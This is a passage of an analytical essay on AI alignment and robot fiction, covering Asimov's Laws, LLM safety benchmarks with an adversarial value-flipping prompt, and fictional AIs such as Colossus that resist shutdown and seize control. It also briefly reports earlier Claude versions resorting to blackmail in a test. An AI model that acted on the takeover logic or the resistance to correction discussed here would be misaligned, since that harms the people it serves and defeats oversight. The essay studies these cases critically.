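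Many people dislike putting a price on harm. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a hospital administrator who has $1.2 million and must choose between a child's $1 million liver transplant and other needs, such as maintaining a scanner. In a psychology experiment, many people were angry that an administrator would even consider this choice. But if no other way of spending the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices are consistent with some price per life, whether or not anybody states it. An administrator who refuses to compare costs will probably save fewer people.

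Yudkowsky also rejected the Laws for the more general reason that they are "not a utility function". A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. He argued that agents who don't behave as if they had one will do visibly stupid things. For instance, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxi rides between the three.

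That argument doesn't quite apply to strict priority. A robot that always prefers the safer action, and uses obedience only to break ties, has consistent preferences and won't give up resources only to end up where it started. But it will sacrifice everything else for a negligible gain in safety, and Norvig's observation is enough to show this flaw.

Designers could keep the ranking and tell the robot to ignore any risk below, say, one in a million. It would then fetch the coffee. But small risks add up. The rule would permit ten thousand errands that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million, for a total risk of about 0.9%.

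A utility function isn't enough to make a robot safe, either. Yudkowsky's next example was a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps pouring water until the cauldron overflows, and acknowledged that he was committing the fallacy of arguing from fictional evidence. His reasoning doesn't depend on the film. The robot keeps adding water because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance, and flooding doesn't lower its score. Tiny differences in probability determine what this robot does because it has only one goal, just as they do under strict priority, where only the top goal affects the choice.

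This problem is hard to see in "Runaround". Before Powell's rescue, two older robots carry the men into sunlight that would kill them within about half an hour. A robot that minimised the chance of harm would have refused. Speedy sees the men there and runs off singing. The First Law seems to have no effect until somebody is in obvious danger. This helps the plot, because otherwise Speedy would have rescued the men on the first trip.

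Asimov did face the problem in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), another story in *I, Robot*. Technicians at a research base sometimes have to work briefly in weak radiation. The brief exposure is harmless, but the robots keep dragging them out in case they stay too long. The managers therefore have some robots built with a First Law that omits the clause about inaction, which Weld and Etzioni later had trouble with too. Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

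This is Norvig's objection without the mathematics, along with a good reason why the obvious repair is dangerous. But although the robots in the two stories obey the same First Law, they respond to risk quite differently. Asimov could make them as cautious as each plot required, so neither story is evidence of how cautious a real robot would be.

### Harm, humans and cotton

A robot can't calculate a chance of harm until someone has defined harm. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the Laws as the traditional example of controlling a machine with written rules. He too pointed out that tiny risks would make the lower Laws useless, but most of his questions were about meaning. How should a robot compare a large risk to a few people with a small risk to many? Do ugly buildings or social injustice count as harm, and how do they compare with physical pain? Does it harm a sadist to stop him tormenting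 his victim? Who counts as a human being, and why do the Laws exclude animals and digital minds?

Asimov had explored some of these questions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that many of his puzzle plots depend on quibbles over definitions, such as that of "human". In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear and hurts them far more in the end.

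Asimov's clearest account of why harm is hard to define is in "The Evitable Conflict", though his example is cotton. An official tells Byerley that the Machines can't replace the buyers who grade cotton by pulling a tuft from a bale and feeling it. The buyers weigh dozens of qualities they can't name, so nobody can give a Machine the data it would need. People also find harm easier to recognise than to define. Yet in the same story the Machines can judge what would harm humanity as a whole.

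In the mid-2000s McCauley emailed a handful of AI and robotics researchers to ask whether anyone could build the Laws into future robots. He published five of the replies in *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. Three of them raised the problem of meaning:

- James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how anyone could encode "come to harm" in a digital computer, which deals only with logic and numbers.
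- Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that most robots couldn't even recognise a person as a person. They would also have to predict what each possible action might lead to.
- Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham noted that a good parent may forcibly hold back a child in danger, which might count as harm if a stranger did it. He also objected to the Laws on moral grounds. If a robot is as intelligent as a person and has as many friends and dependants, he saw no reason to give it different ethical rules.

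Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California said that roboticists did not take the Laws seriously enough to put them in textbooks. In her experience, safety depends on complex software spread throughout a robot, which is hard to reduce to a hierarchy of rules. She still considered Asimov's general aims a priority for any robot that works with people.

David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, came closest to Norvig's objection. A robot can look for people before it moves its arm, but it may fail to see someone. Looking is also an action, so the robot would have to check its possible consequences too. Bourne concluded that a robot can never be certain that an action is safe, but he thought it should look anyway, as a sensible person would. Under strict priority, though, the robot would have to keep looking for as long as one more look reduced the risk.

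Bourne also thought the Third Law should be stronger than Asimov made it. People make mistakes when they program robots, so most robots refuse a command to move faster than their design allows, much as a computer asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. On this view, Speedy's makers were right to make him cautious, but they should also have had him report the danger and ask what to do.

Five replies from people McCauley picked can't show what the whole field believed. The objections about meaning were strong at the time, but they mostly concerned what computers could do with ordinary words, which has since changed.

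### Giving the Laws to a language model

Roboticists in 2009 said they couldn't build in the Laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025 a robot's controller could be a language model that reads English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes this change. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt.

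They also built a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some questions come from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator has added a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. Others come from American hospital reports of injuries, and a smaller group describes moral dilemmas. The model reads an instruction and decides whether it breaks the constitution, or whether it is undesirable if the model has no constitution. The model's score is the percentage of its answers that match human judgements, and guessing would score about 50%.

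In a second "adversary" version, the model is instructed in the prompt to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution it has. This tests whether the rules would help if the model's own values were corrupted.

A companion paper uses the same method on questions drawn from fiction. The table gives scores from both papers for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that was several generations old by late 2026:

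| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | Fiction, normal | Fiction, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Best constitution written by the model | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The Laws therefore do fairly well as a prompt. Some of the improvement probably comes from the change of question, because it is easier to say whether an instruction breaks a rule than whether it is undesirable. On the hospital questions alone, the Laws slightly lowered Gemini's score and slightly raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The best constitutions in the table have 128 rules and are about 300,000 characters long, far too long for most people to check.

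The Laws are amended automatically by a model that searches for a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, a robot that "may not injure a human being" might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model changes the rule to say that the robot should minimise harm. This is sensible advice for a surgeon, but a robot that put minimising harm strictly above obedience would never fetch the coffee, because doing so carries a tiny risk of hurting someone. The tests don't expose this problem because a language model interprets the rule as a person would and does not calculate risks to one part in ten billion.

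A model that can use the word "harm" still has to deal with borderline cases. In a live demonstration, a model under one constitution had to protect fragile items and living things, and it objected to cutting a banana because bananas are fragile and to cutting an egg because an egg is alive. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana objection a failure of common sense, but say the egg raises a moral question on which people disagree. Better language skills can fix the first kind of error but can't settle moral questions like the second, which make up most of Bostrom's questions.

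### A test made from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) created its fiction-based questions by asking Gemini to recall 824 works, including 95 scientific books, and list the moments when a robot or AI makes a decision. For each decision, Gemini described the situation, what the machine did, and some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

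The scores come from a much smaller set of 51 questions based on *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, "Runaround", Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not fiction. Three people judged the possible answers, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time, against 79.4% for Gemini without rules. The paper's abstract presents its highest score, 95.8%, as a success for constitutions generated from science fiction, but in the main results table that score is for Asimov's Three Laws after one amendment. The unamended Laws scored 91.0%, or nine fewer matching answers.

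The low score for fictional machines is weak evidence about real ones, because authors choose the machines' decisions to make a good story. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which also affected the rules that Gemini derived from the stories. One rule from *R.U.R.*, in which robots rise against humanity, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A household robot doesn't need that exception, and Gemini removed it only in a later round of amendments.

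The researchers also argue, more boldly, that a generally capable AI will naturally acquire common sense, so a disaster like the paperclip maximiser's is unlikely. They put Gemini in the maximiser's place, and it rejected taking over the world's economy even when told that human survival depended on unlimited paperclips.

Their evidence doesn't support this. The model had to say which actions people would find acceptable, whereas Bostrom's worry was about a machine that knows this but has no reason to care. Choosing the right answer in a quiz is also easier than acting well. Some earlier versions of Claude resorted to blackmail when Anthropic's researchers gave them a fictional scene in which they could act.

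The benchmark shows that a language model can apply words such as "harm" to many unfamiliar situations in roughly the way people do, which is a good reply to Kuffner and Blank. But the situations may be more familiar than they look, because Gemini generated them from what it learned in training, and its training data probably included many opinions about HAL and Skynet.

Its memory was also unreliable. One of the two questions based on "Runaround" swaps the Second and Third Laws, and describes a robot that has decided its own survival matters more than orders. All three people accepted one possible answer, that the robot should obey and return to the pool, but Gemini, with a constitution of 128 rules, rejected it because the robot might get damaged. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that long lists of rules may need to state which ones matter most. Asimov's ranking does this, although a robot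 that applied it strictly would give too little weight to its own safety.

### What the plots needed

Asimov anticipated more of the real objections to the Three Laws than his critics usually acknowledge. His stories include rules that conflict, disputed meanings of "human" and "harm", robots that can't ignore a negligible risk, and machines that protect themselves and hide their reasons in order to do good. He gives much less attention to how anyone could check a machine's idea of what is good for people.

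Asimov's stories also assume that engineers can install the Laws. In "Runaround", one of the old robots comes to rescue Powell even though he orders it to stay away, because nothing can overcome the First Law. Blank told McCauley that nobody would know how to wire such a rule into a complex robot, any more than surgeons could operate on people's brains to stop them breaking the law. Putting the Laws in a prompt is easy but much weaker. Gemini's score with the Three Laws fell from 91.0% to 70.9% when a few extra sentences told it to confuse good with bad.

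Asimov had a good reason to leave out the possibility that building the Laws into a robot might fail. His readers enjoy working out how a robot that must obey the Laws could have behaved so strangely, and that possibility would remove the puzzle.

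## Do Colossus and "With Folded Hands" show perverse instantiation?

The machines in "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* each have one broad purpose, to keep people safe, and they end up ruling the people they protect. In perverse instantiation, a machine meets its stated goal in a way its makers would have refused. The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" come close to this, while Colossus is harder to judge. A short episode in James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) fits the definition better than either.

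### "With Folded Hands"

Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. He finds a rival shop run by small black robots called humanoids, which are far better than anything he stocks. They offer their services for free, and soon they have replaced the town's police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm".

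The humanoids define harm very broadly. They forbid anything that might cause an injury, which in Underhill's house includes cooking. They take away his wife's novels because the characters are unhappy. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as a humanoid. The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist, and the patients are happy afterwards.

The family's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sixty years earlier he discovered a new force on the planet Wing IV, and the discovery led to a war that destroyed his world. He built the humanoids to look after people, and he designed them so that no human, including himself, could interfere with them and misuse them. He and Underhill try to destroy their controls on Wing IV and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up contented and remembers nothing of his past. On the drive home,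 Underhill assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy.

The designer's intentions are unusually clear in this story. Sledge would have refused this outcome, because he risks his life trying to undo it. But the humanoids may not satisfy their instructions, since they serve and guard people but don't obey anyone who asks to be left alone. The Prime Directive doesn't rank serving, obeying and guarding, and the humanoids act as if guarding came first. If that priority were strict, obedience would almost never matter, for the reason Norvig gave about Asimov's Second Law.

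The brain surgery raises a further doubt, because most people would call it harm to remove a man's memories against his will. The humanoids can count it as protection only if harm means just injury or unhappiness. On that reading the surgery works well, and it closely resembles the electrodes that Bostrom's machine uses to make people happy. The story shows perverse instantiation if Sledge built in that narrow meaning, but not if he built in the ordinary one and the humanoids got it wrong. Williamson doesn't say which meaning Sledge built in.

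### *Colossus* as a novel and a film

In both versions, the American government gives a computer called Colossus sole and irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus immediately detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines exchange mathematics that no human can follow. Alarmed, the leaders of both countries cut the link, and the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, tries to disarm it in secret. Colossus finds out, announces that it now controls the world, and tells Forbin that he will come to love it.

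Some differences between the versions affect how well the story fits the definition. In the novel, Colossus's job is to defend the United States of North America, and the government expects this to make the whole world safer too. But when Colossus discovers the sabotage, it punishes the country by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, which is hard to describe as defence.

The film's Colossus detonates two sabotaged warheads in their silos instead, one in California and one in Ukraine. It also describes its purpose more broadly in its broadcast to the world, which Fehlinger (2001) transcribed in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." By that standard, Colossus can claim success. It says it will allow no more wars and will "restrain Man", and that it had to kill thousands to prevent the deaths of millions.

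In the film, Forbin answers the prediction that he will love Colossus with "Never!" The novel adds a final "Never?", which leaves open whether he will come to accept its rule. If he would, it is less certain that Colossus's makers would have refused the outcome had they known everything. Susan Calvin's approval of the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" raises the same doubt about that story.

### The ridge in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*

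Hogan's novel opens on the Moon, where a survey team asks the computer network to remove a ridge. The team expects it to use earth-moving equipment. The network instead bombards the ridge with rock from a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that normally throws lunar material into space. This method is faster, but it nearly kills the people nearby.

The network has done exactly what the team asked, without grudge or ambition, and without realising that anyone would object. Hogan's example also shows why a single repair would not be enough. If the programmers banned the use of the launcher against the ground, the nearest unblocked strategy might be to blast the ridge with explosives while the team was still there. A constraint like the one Weld and Etzioni proposed, that no step of the plan may endanger a person, would rule out both plans, but only if the network could tell where people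 were and what would endanger them.

Only the opening of the novel is a clear case of perverse instantiation. In the rest, scientists worry about what a more capable network might do, so they build one on a space station, give it a drive to survive, and try to switch it off. The fight that follows comes from that drive, which they installed on purpose as a test.

### Comparing the machines

| | "With Folded Hands" | *Colossus* | *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (opening) |
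|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "To serve and obey and guard men from harm" | Defend the country (novel); prevent war (film, in the machine's own words) | Remove a ridge |
| What its makers meant | Help people without taking over their lives | Deter an attack while human leaders went on governing | Clear the ground without endangering anyone |
| What the machine did | Banned all risk and operated on people who resisted | Took control of the world and killed thousands | Bombarded the ridge with people nearby |
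| Did this satisfy the words? | "Guard", on one meaning of harm; "obey", often not | "Prevent war", arguably; "defend the country", badly | Yes |
| Did the machine understand the intention? | Unclear; objections make no difference to it | Yes | No |
| What else did the author add? | A design that nobody can alter | A design that nobody can alter, a claim to superiority, and plans for science | Nothing in this episode |

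In Williamson's story and in *Colossus*, the makers deliberately gave up the ability to correct the machine. Sledge feared that people would misuse the humanoids, and Forbin's government feared Soviet sabotage. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous series by an AI researcher, contrasts Colossus with HAL in *2001*. HAL comes from a space programme, so an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus, whose military builders worried more about other people than about the machine, has no such safeguard.

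Making Colossus impossible to unplug makes the damage permanent, but it has nothing to do with how the goal is worded. With the same orders and a working off switch, Colossus might still have tried to take over, but Forbin could have stopped it on the first day. A machine with a perfectly chosen goal would also be dangerous behind the same defences if it malfunctioned. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long analysis of the film's computer, finds most of the plot believable but objects that real engineers would not make the machine impossible to unplug.

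The weapons are also a separate cause of what happens in the film. Bostrom's smile-maximiser has to acquire the power to paralyse everyone's face, whereas the President gives Colossus its missiles. Pynadath jokes that Colossus could have done as well with one simple rule, to bomb anyone who refuses a demand. Much of the plot would follow from giving the missiles to any machine that makes threats, however stupid it is.

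### Does Colossus want peace or power?

Critics disagree about why Colossus takes over. Cynthia C. Scott argues in *Strange Horizons* that its aim requires absolute power, because humans cause wars and Colossus must therefore control humans. Pynadath writes that Colossus "solves its task" by enslaving the world, and calls it well-intentioned but out of control. Science Fiction Filmsite instead presents it as a perfect example of a powerful machine that turns on its makers.

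There is a good case that the order to prevent war is enough to explain the killing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 500 million people and that Colossus kills 10,000 to frighten everyone into obedience. Let *p* be the amount by which this lowers the chance of war. A machine that compared only the expected number of deaths would go ahead whenever

*p* × 500,000,000 > 10,000

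which is true of any *p* above 1 in 50,000. Such a machine needs no love of power to become a tyrant. Sci-fi Interfaces reasons similarly from an estimate that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people in history. Set against another billion deaths, a million looks like a bargain to "a thing that thinks in numbers".

The calculation depends on a forecast that nobody in the film can check. Viewers have little besides Forbin's word that Colossus understands the world so well, and Colossus never shows how it knows that millions would have died. As Sci-fi Interfaces points out, people got through the worst of the Cold War without a computer dictator. The takeover might therefore have killed thousands of people and prevented nothing, although Colossus may have judged the risk correctly and the world may have been lucky.

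Colossus also treats people better than its stated goal of preventing war requires. The surest way to prevent all future wars would be to kill everyone, and a strong optimiser with that single goal might well choose this, which would be a clear case of edge instantiation. Colossus has enough missiles to try, but it tells Forbin that people who obey will survive, and it promises to end famine and disease.

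Perhaps Colossus is keeping people alive only until it can manage without them. *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001) transcribes a scene from the film in which Colossus says that it needs some human skills but that "This position may change." Forbin concludes that humanity is living under the threat of extinction. If Colossus intends to keep people alive even after it stops needing them, its goal must include something besides preventing war.

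The best evidence that Colossus wants more than peace is its plan to extend itself into machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge", which will solve the mysteries of the universe. Solving them has no obvious use in preventing war. Colossus has also designed a larger computer, and it tells Forbin that it is vastly superior to humans.

But all of this can also serve peace. Scientific knowledge might help Colossus predict and control people, and an end to famine would give them a reason to defend it. Sci-fi Interfaces attributes Colossus's upgrades, control of weapons and killings to instrumental convergence, which almost any goal would produce. Colossus would therefore behave similarly for most of the film whether it wanted only peace or wanted to rule.

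The plot could distinguish these two motives only by making peace and power conflict. For example, Forbin could offer a reliable treaty under which every country gave up its weapons and both computers shut down. A machine that cared only about preventing war would accept if the treaty worked better than its own rule, while one that wanted to rule would refuse. Nobody in the film makes such an offer. The clearest statement of Colossus's instructions also comes from Colossus itself, and a machine that wanted power would have good reason to say it was only following orders.

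Colossus understands that people would object. It tells its audience that they will complain of losing their freedom, then replies that freedom is an illusion and that all they will lose is pride. When Forbin says that he wants a woman every night, it corrects him: "Not 'want'... 'require'." Sci-fi Interfaces finds no point where Colossus misunderstands what people say to it, and no sign that it can question its goals. In this respect, Colossus resembles Bostrom's smile-maximiser.

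The order to prevent war explains the takeover reasonably well, but not everything Colossus says it will do. The film is a plausible case of perverse instantiation for a viewer who believes the broadcast. The novel is a weaker case, at least if the order was to defend the country, because no reading of that order includes attacking Los Angeles.

### What the Extropians saw in the film

Members of the Extropians mailing list, who discussed how technology might transform humanity, began talking about *Colossus* after a television broadcast in November 2000. When Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, watched the film again in January 2001, he noticed for the first time the runaway feedback loop that Yudkowsky had described, a version of Good's intelligence explosion. He expected film critics to see a parable about the Cold War or faceless bureaucracy, but he took the computer literally.

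Fehlinger's evidence came from details early in the film. Forbin runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, and Colossus finishes it in 6.45. Forbin later tells the President that Colossus's computing power has grown about 200-fold, which roughly agrees with those figures. Colossus cannot yet change its own hardware, so Fehlinger inferred that it must be rewriting its software. By the end of the film it is sending out designs for new hardware, which would start a further round of improvement.

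Fehlinger was sympathetic to Colossus, arguing that each of its violent acts is a response to human provocation. It launches the first missile after the leaders cut its link to Guardian, and it has two programmers shot after they try to overload it. He thought that if Colossus is sincere in its final broadcast, its intentions are benevolent and it has saved far more lives than it has taken.

This describes the order of events correctly but makes the violence sound more defensive than it is. Most of the provocations are people's attempts to regain control of their own weapons. A machine ordered to protect would resist those attempts whenever they reduced its ability to do so, however kind its intentions were. Fehlinger treated the killings as retaliation and did not ask whether the order given to Colossus was flawed.

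Yudkowsky replied that he and the other two members of the Singularity Institute's board had just watched the film. He had no sympathy for Forbin, and said the film looked like something from a television special called "World's Most Predictable Disasters". When another character told Forbin that the deaths weren't his fault, Yudkowsky called out, "Yes it is!" He thought that anyone who builds a huge self-improving AI should expect and plan for a hard takeoff (a very rapid rise in its abilities), and that being shocked when it happens was "blind gibbering incompetence".

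This is a fair criticism of Forbin, but planning for rapid improvement would not have been enough. A better-prepared team that gave Colossus the same order would have had the same problem, perhaps sooner. Yudkowsky may have assumed that good planning includes choosing the right goals, since he ended the message by saying that Friendly AI programmers shouldn't indulge in angst. But he blamed the designers for failing to expect self-improvement and did not discuss what they told Colossus to do.

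Sandberg came closest to discussing the goal. Two days later Sandberg wrote that Colossus seemed to have "a very simple value function", and that choosing an AI's values was probably the most complex problem of all. That sounds like Bostrom's worry, but his argument was about speed. He pictured a program P that proposes a numbered list of possible replacements, P(1), P(2) and so on. A value function V scores each one, and the highest scorer takes over:

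P<sub>new</sub> = argmax<sub>i</sub> V(P(i))

The program can learn only from the scores which changes are good. A very simple V provides little information, so the program has to find most of what it needs by trial and error. As the programs grow more complex, there are also far more candidates to search. Sandberg guessed that intelligence would grow no faster than the logarithm of time. For example, if the first step up took 10 days, the second might come on day 100 and the third on day 1,000. He concluded that a simple goal would make Colossus slow, but did not say it would be dangerous.

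Yudkowsky objected that real progress doesn't look like this. Biological evolution did not produce most of its results in the first million years, and human technology has been speeding up. By then the two were arguing about the mathematics of search and no longer discussing the film. In another branch of the thread, Harvey Newstrom made fun of the computers in *Jurassic Park*.

They had already come across the idea of a badly specified goal. In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported an example that Minsky had given at a recent gathering: an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering with its work. Yudkowsky thought Minsky hadn't got very far. The example fits the film well, because Colossus also has a task and tells the world that it does "not tolerate interference". But neither Yudkowsky nor Fehlinger made the connection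 three months later.

### When did alignment writers cite Williamson?

Minsky cited "With Folded Hands" in 1984. After that, references to it by people working on alignment are hard to find until the 2010s. Yudkowsky's June 2001 reading list includes Hogan's novel but not Williamson's story.

In March 2012, Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published a timeline of early ideas about AI risk that does credit Williamson. In the entry for 1947, he writes that human values are complex and fragile, so a rule that omits some of them can have terrible results. He describes the humanoids' behaviour as a perverse instantiation "in the language of Bostrom", whose book was still two years from publication. Muehlhauser already had the concept and its name when he applied them to the 65-year-old story.

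In the timeline, Muehlhauser cites *Colossus* instead for its arms race between two superpowers, in which one side's computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet. Fehlinger had already noted that either the American or the Soviet machine could have started the process and that neither country could veto it. So although Muehlhauser was looking for early examples of perverse instantiation and had just found one in Williamson, he used *Colossus* to illustrate something else.

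Muehlhauser also paired Jones's novel with a non-fiction argument from the same year that reaches much the same ending. Cade (1966), as Muehlhauser quotes him, reasoned that a country with a superhuman machine would want its advice on major decisions. The advice would get worse if the government restricted the machine's information, but without restrictions the government would in effect hand over control. Other countries would then have to do the same or accept domination.

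These dates are evidence against the claim that alignment writers got the concept of perverse instantiation from robot fiction. If "With Folded Hands" had been an important source, they would probably have mentioned it while working out the idea, and recognised the same pattern in *Colossus* when they watched it. Muehlhauser told a reader of the timeline that he had thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, and that he had found none.

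The evidence isn't conclusive, because people often forget where they got an idea, and technical writers may leave novels out of their references. Minsky is a possible link, since he knew Williamson's story and later gave the Goldbach example to an audience that included Yudkowsky. But Minsky had other sources, including Wiener's argument about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and Yudkowsky doesn't connect the example with Williamson in his report.

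Williamson's own account suggests that the story's origin was more personal than technical. In a 1991 interview he said he wrote it just after the Second World War, when he was worried that well-meant inventions might have disastrous consequences and wanted to show that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive. He saw only much later how much the story owed to his early childhood on a ranch in the mountains of Mexico. His mother was so afraid of the dangers around them that she kept him in a crib long after he needed to get out and crawl, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

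## Did tales of genies and golems clarify the problem?

Alignment writers seldom mentioned Williamson's humanoids but often mentioned servants from much older tales. A genie grants a wish word for word, and a golem, a clay figure that obeys its maker, keeps working long after anyone wants it to. Wiener had used such tales in 1960 to explain why people must give a machine the purpose they really want. Later writers used them to illustrate two different claims, that a machine may fail to understand an order and that it may know exactly what the speaker meant and still have no reason to do it.

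### The Devil's Contract problem

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that much of the fiction about rogue AIs depends on an AI following the letter of an order but not its spirit, as djinn, fairies and the Devil do in older stories. He called this the Devil's Contract problem.

The problem takes two forms. In a diabolic misreading, the servant resents its master and twists the order on purpose. Someone who wishes for renewed youth becomes a baby, and someone who asks for a long life becomes a giant tortoise. In a golemic misreading, the servant doesn't understand what its master wants, so it digs a ditch ten miles long or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky admitted that he took the last two examples from Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*, not from folklore.

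He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. For example, if a wish leaves three details open and each can take any value from 0 to 5, every interpretation is a point in a cube. The points that satisfy the words of the wish form a region inside the cube. Interpretations near the centre of the region fit both the letter and the spirit of the wish, while those at the edges fit only the letter. A diabolic servant's own desires push it towards the edges. A golemic servant can't tell which points people would find more acceptable, so it picks one at random.

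When a wish leaves many details open, a servant that fills them in at random will usually get something wrong, even if it has no ill will. Suppose there are 50 details, and for each one 95% of the permitted values would be fine. The chance of getting all of them right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

A strong optimiser looks for the point that scores highest on its goal, without resentment and without choosing at random. If that point lies at an edge, the optimiser will go there every time, which is called edge instantiation. Yudkowsky came close to describing this when he wrote that some of the better speculations give the AI an unforeseen tendency that isn't at all human. But he thought most of what people wrote was "diabolic fairy tales".

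Yudkowsky thought that people raised the Devil's Contract problem "far too often given its relative severity and probability". In too many discussions, he thought, one person worded a wish with endless special clauses and another asked how the AI might misread it. He argued that the problem can't be a feature of every mind, because people carry out their own wishes without this trouble. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't pave it over, spend a lifetime crossing it, or turn the universe into streets to cross.

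That is correct, but people cross streets sensibly because they also care about getting to work, staying alive and leaving the street usable. An AI would have to acquire similar concerns. Yudkowsky hoped to supply them by giving it the reasons behind its makers' wishes. He didn't estimate how likely this was to succeed, so he had little basis for his remark about the problem's probability.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about a sceptic's example, in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computers to do so. The example is shocking because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI has behaved badly, so people must have the knowledge needed to judge such cases. He suggested that an AI that fully understood this knowledge might not need a compromise in its design. The AI would also have to act on what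 it understood, and much of the later dispute was about that step.

### A device with no mind

Six years later, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) replaced the genie with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that contains a tiny time machine. The pump resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by changing the chance of a reset for each. For example, suppose the pump resets time 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails. Only 1% of the heads remain, against 99% of the tails, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

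In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building and can't go in to rescue their elderly mother. The pump doesn't accept English, so they show it her photograph and set it to be less likely to reset time the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it almost always resets time. In the future that survives, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

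Some invented numbers show why the pump prefers an explosion to a rescue. Suppose that without the pump there is one chance in 100 that a firefighter carries the mother 30 metres away, and one in a million that an explosion throws her 100 metres. The user has set the chance of avoiding a reset at one in a million for 30 metres and one in ten for 100 metres:

| Outcome | Chance without the pump | Chance of avoiding a reset | Product |
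|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, 30 metres | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Explosion, 100 metres | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁷ |

The explosion is now ten times as likely as the rescue. With a gentler setting, say one in 1,000 for 30 metres, the rescue would be a hundred times as likely as the explosion. The user asked for the wrong thing in both cases, but the mistake does harm only when the pump pushes hard for distance.

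If the user rules out explosions, the mother instead falls from a window and breaks her neck, an example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Yudkowsky mocked the Open-Source Wish Project, whose wish for immortality specified how fast the wisher's injuries should heal and how many days in a row an illness could last. He thought a list of exceptions would have to keep growing until it included the user's opinion of every possible future.

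A genie in a tale might grant a wish badly because it hates the user or misunderstands the wording. The pump has no mind, so it can't hate its user, and nobody gives it a sentence to misread. The mother dies because her child specified only her distance from the building but wanted her alive and well. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe to people only because they don't think of blowing the building up.

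Yudkowsky supported this last point with a real case, which is much better evidence than any tale. Some biologists had argued that if evolution favoured small populations, animals would restrain their own breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in a laboratory, the animals instead cannibalised others, particularly immature females. Selection, which also has no mind, produced a solution that the biologists had missed because they would never have chosen it themselves.

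Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." That is too strong as a general rule, because people safely give narrow goals to thermostats and chess programs. He allowed for this by setting apart genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The claim is more plausible for a device that can bring about almost any physically possible event.

Because the essay removes the mind, the Outcome Pump can't show what a machine that understands its user would do. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He said it was about how complex those values are, and so about how much an AI would have to care about. The example fits that reading, but a reader could easily take a parable about genies as the claim he rejected.

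### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), put a character back into the story. They wanted to show how difficult it is to specify what people want, and used thought experiments from moral philosophy to do it. Their Golem Genie stands for a superintelligent AI. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who thought the comparison incoherent, quotes its two properties in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014):

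- *Superpower*: it can reshape reality, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that people don't expect. If its goal is to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience.
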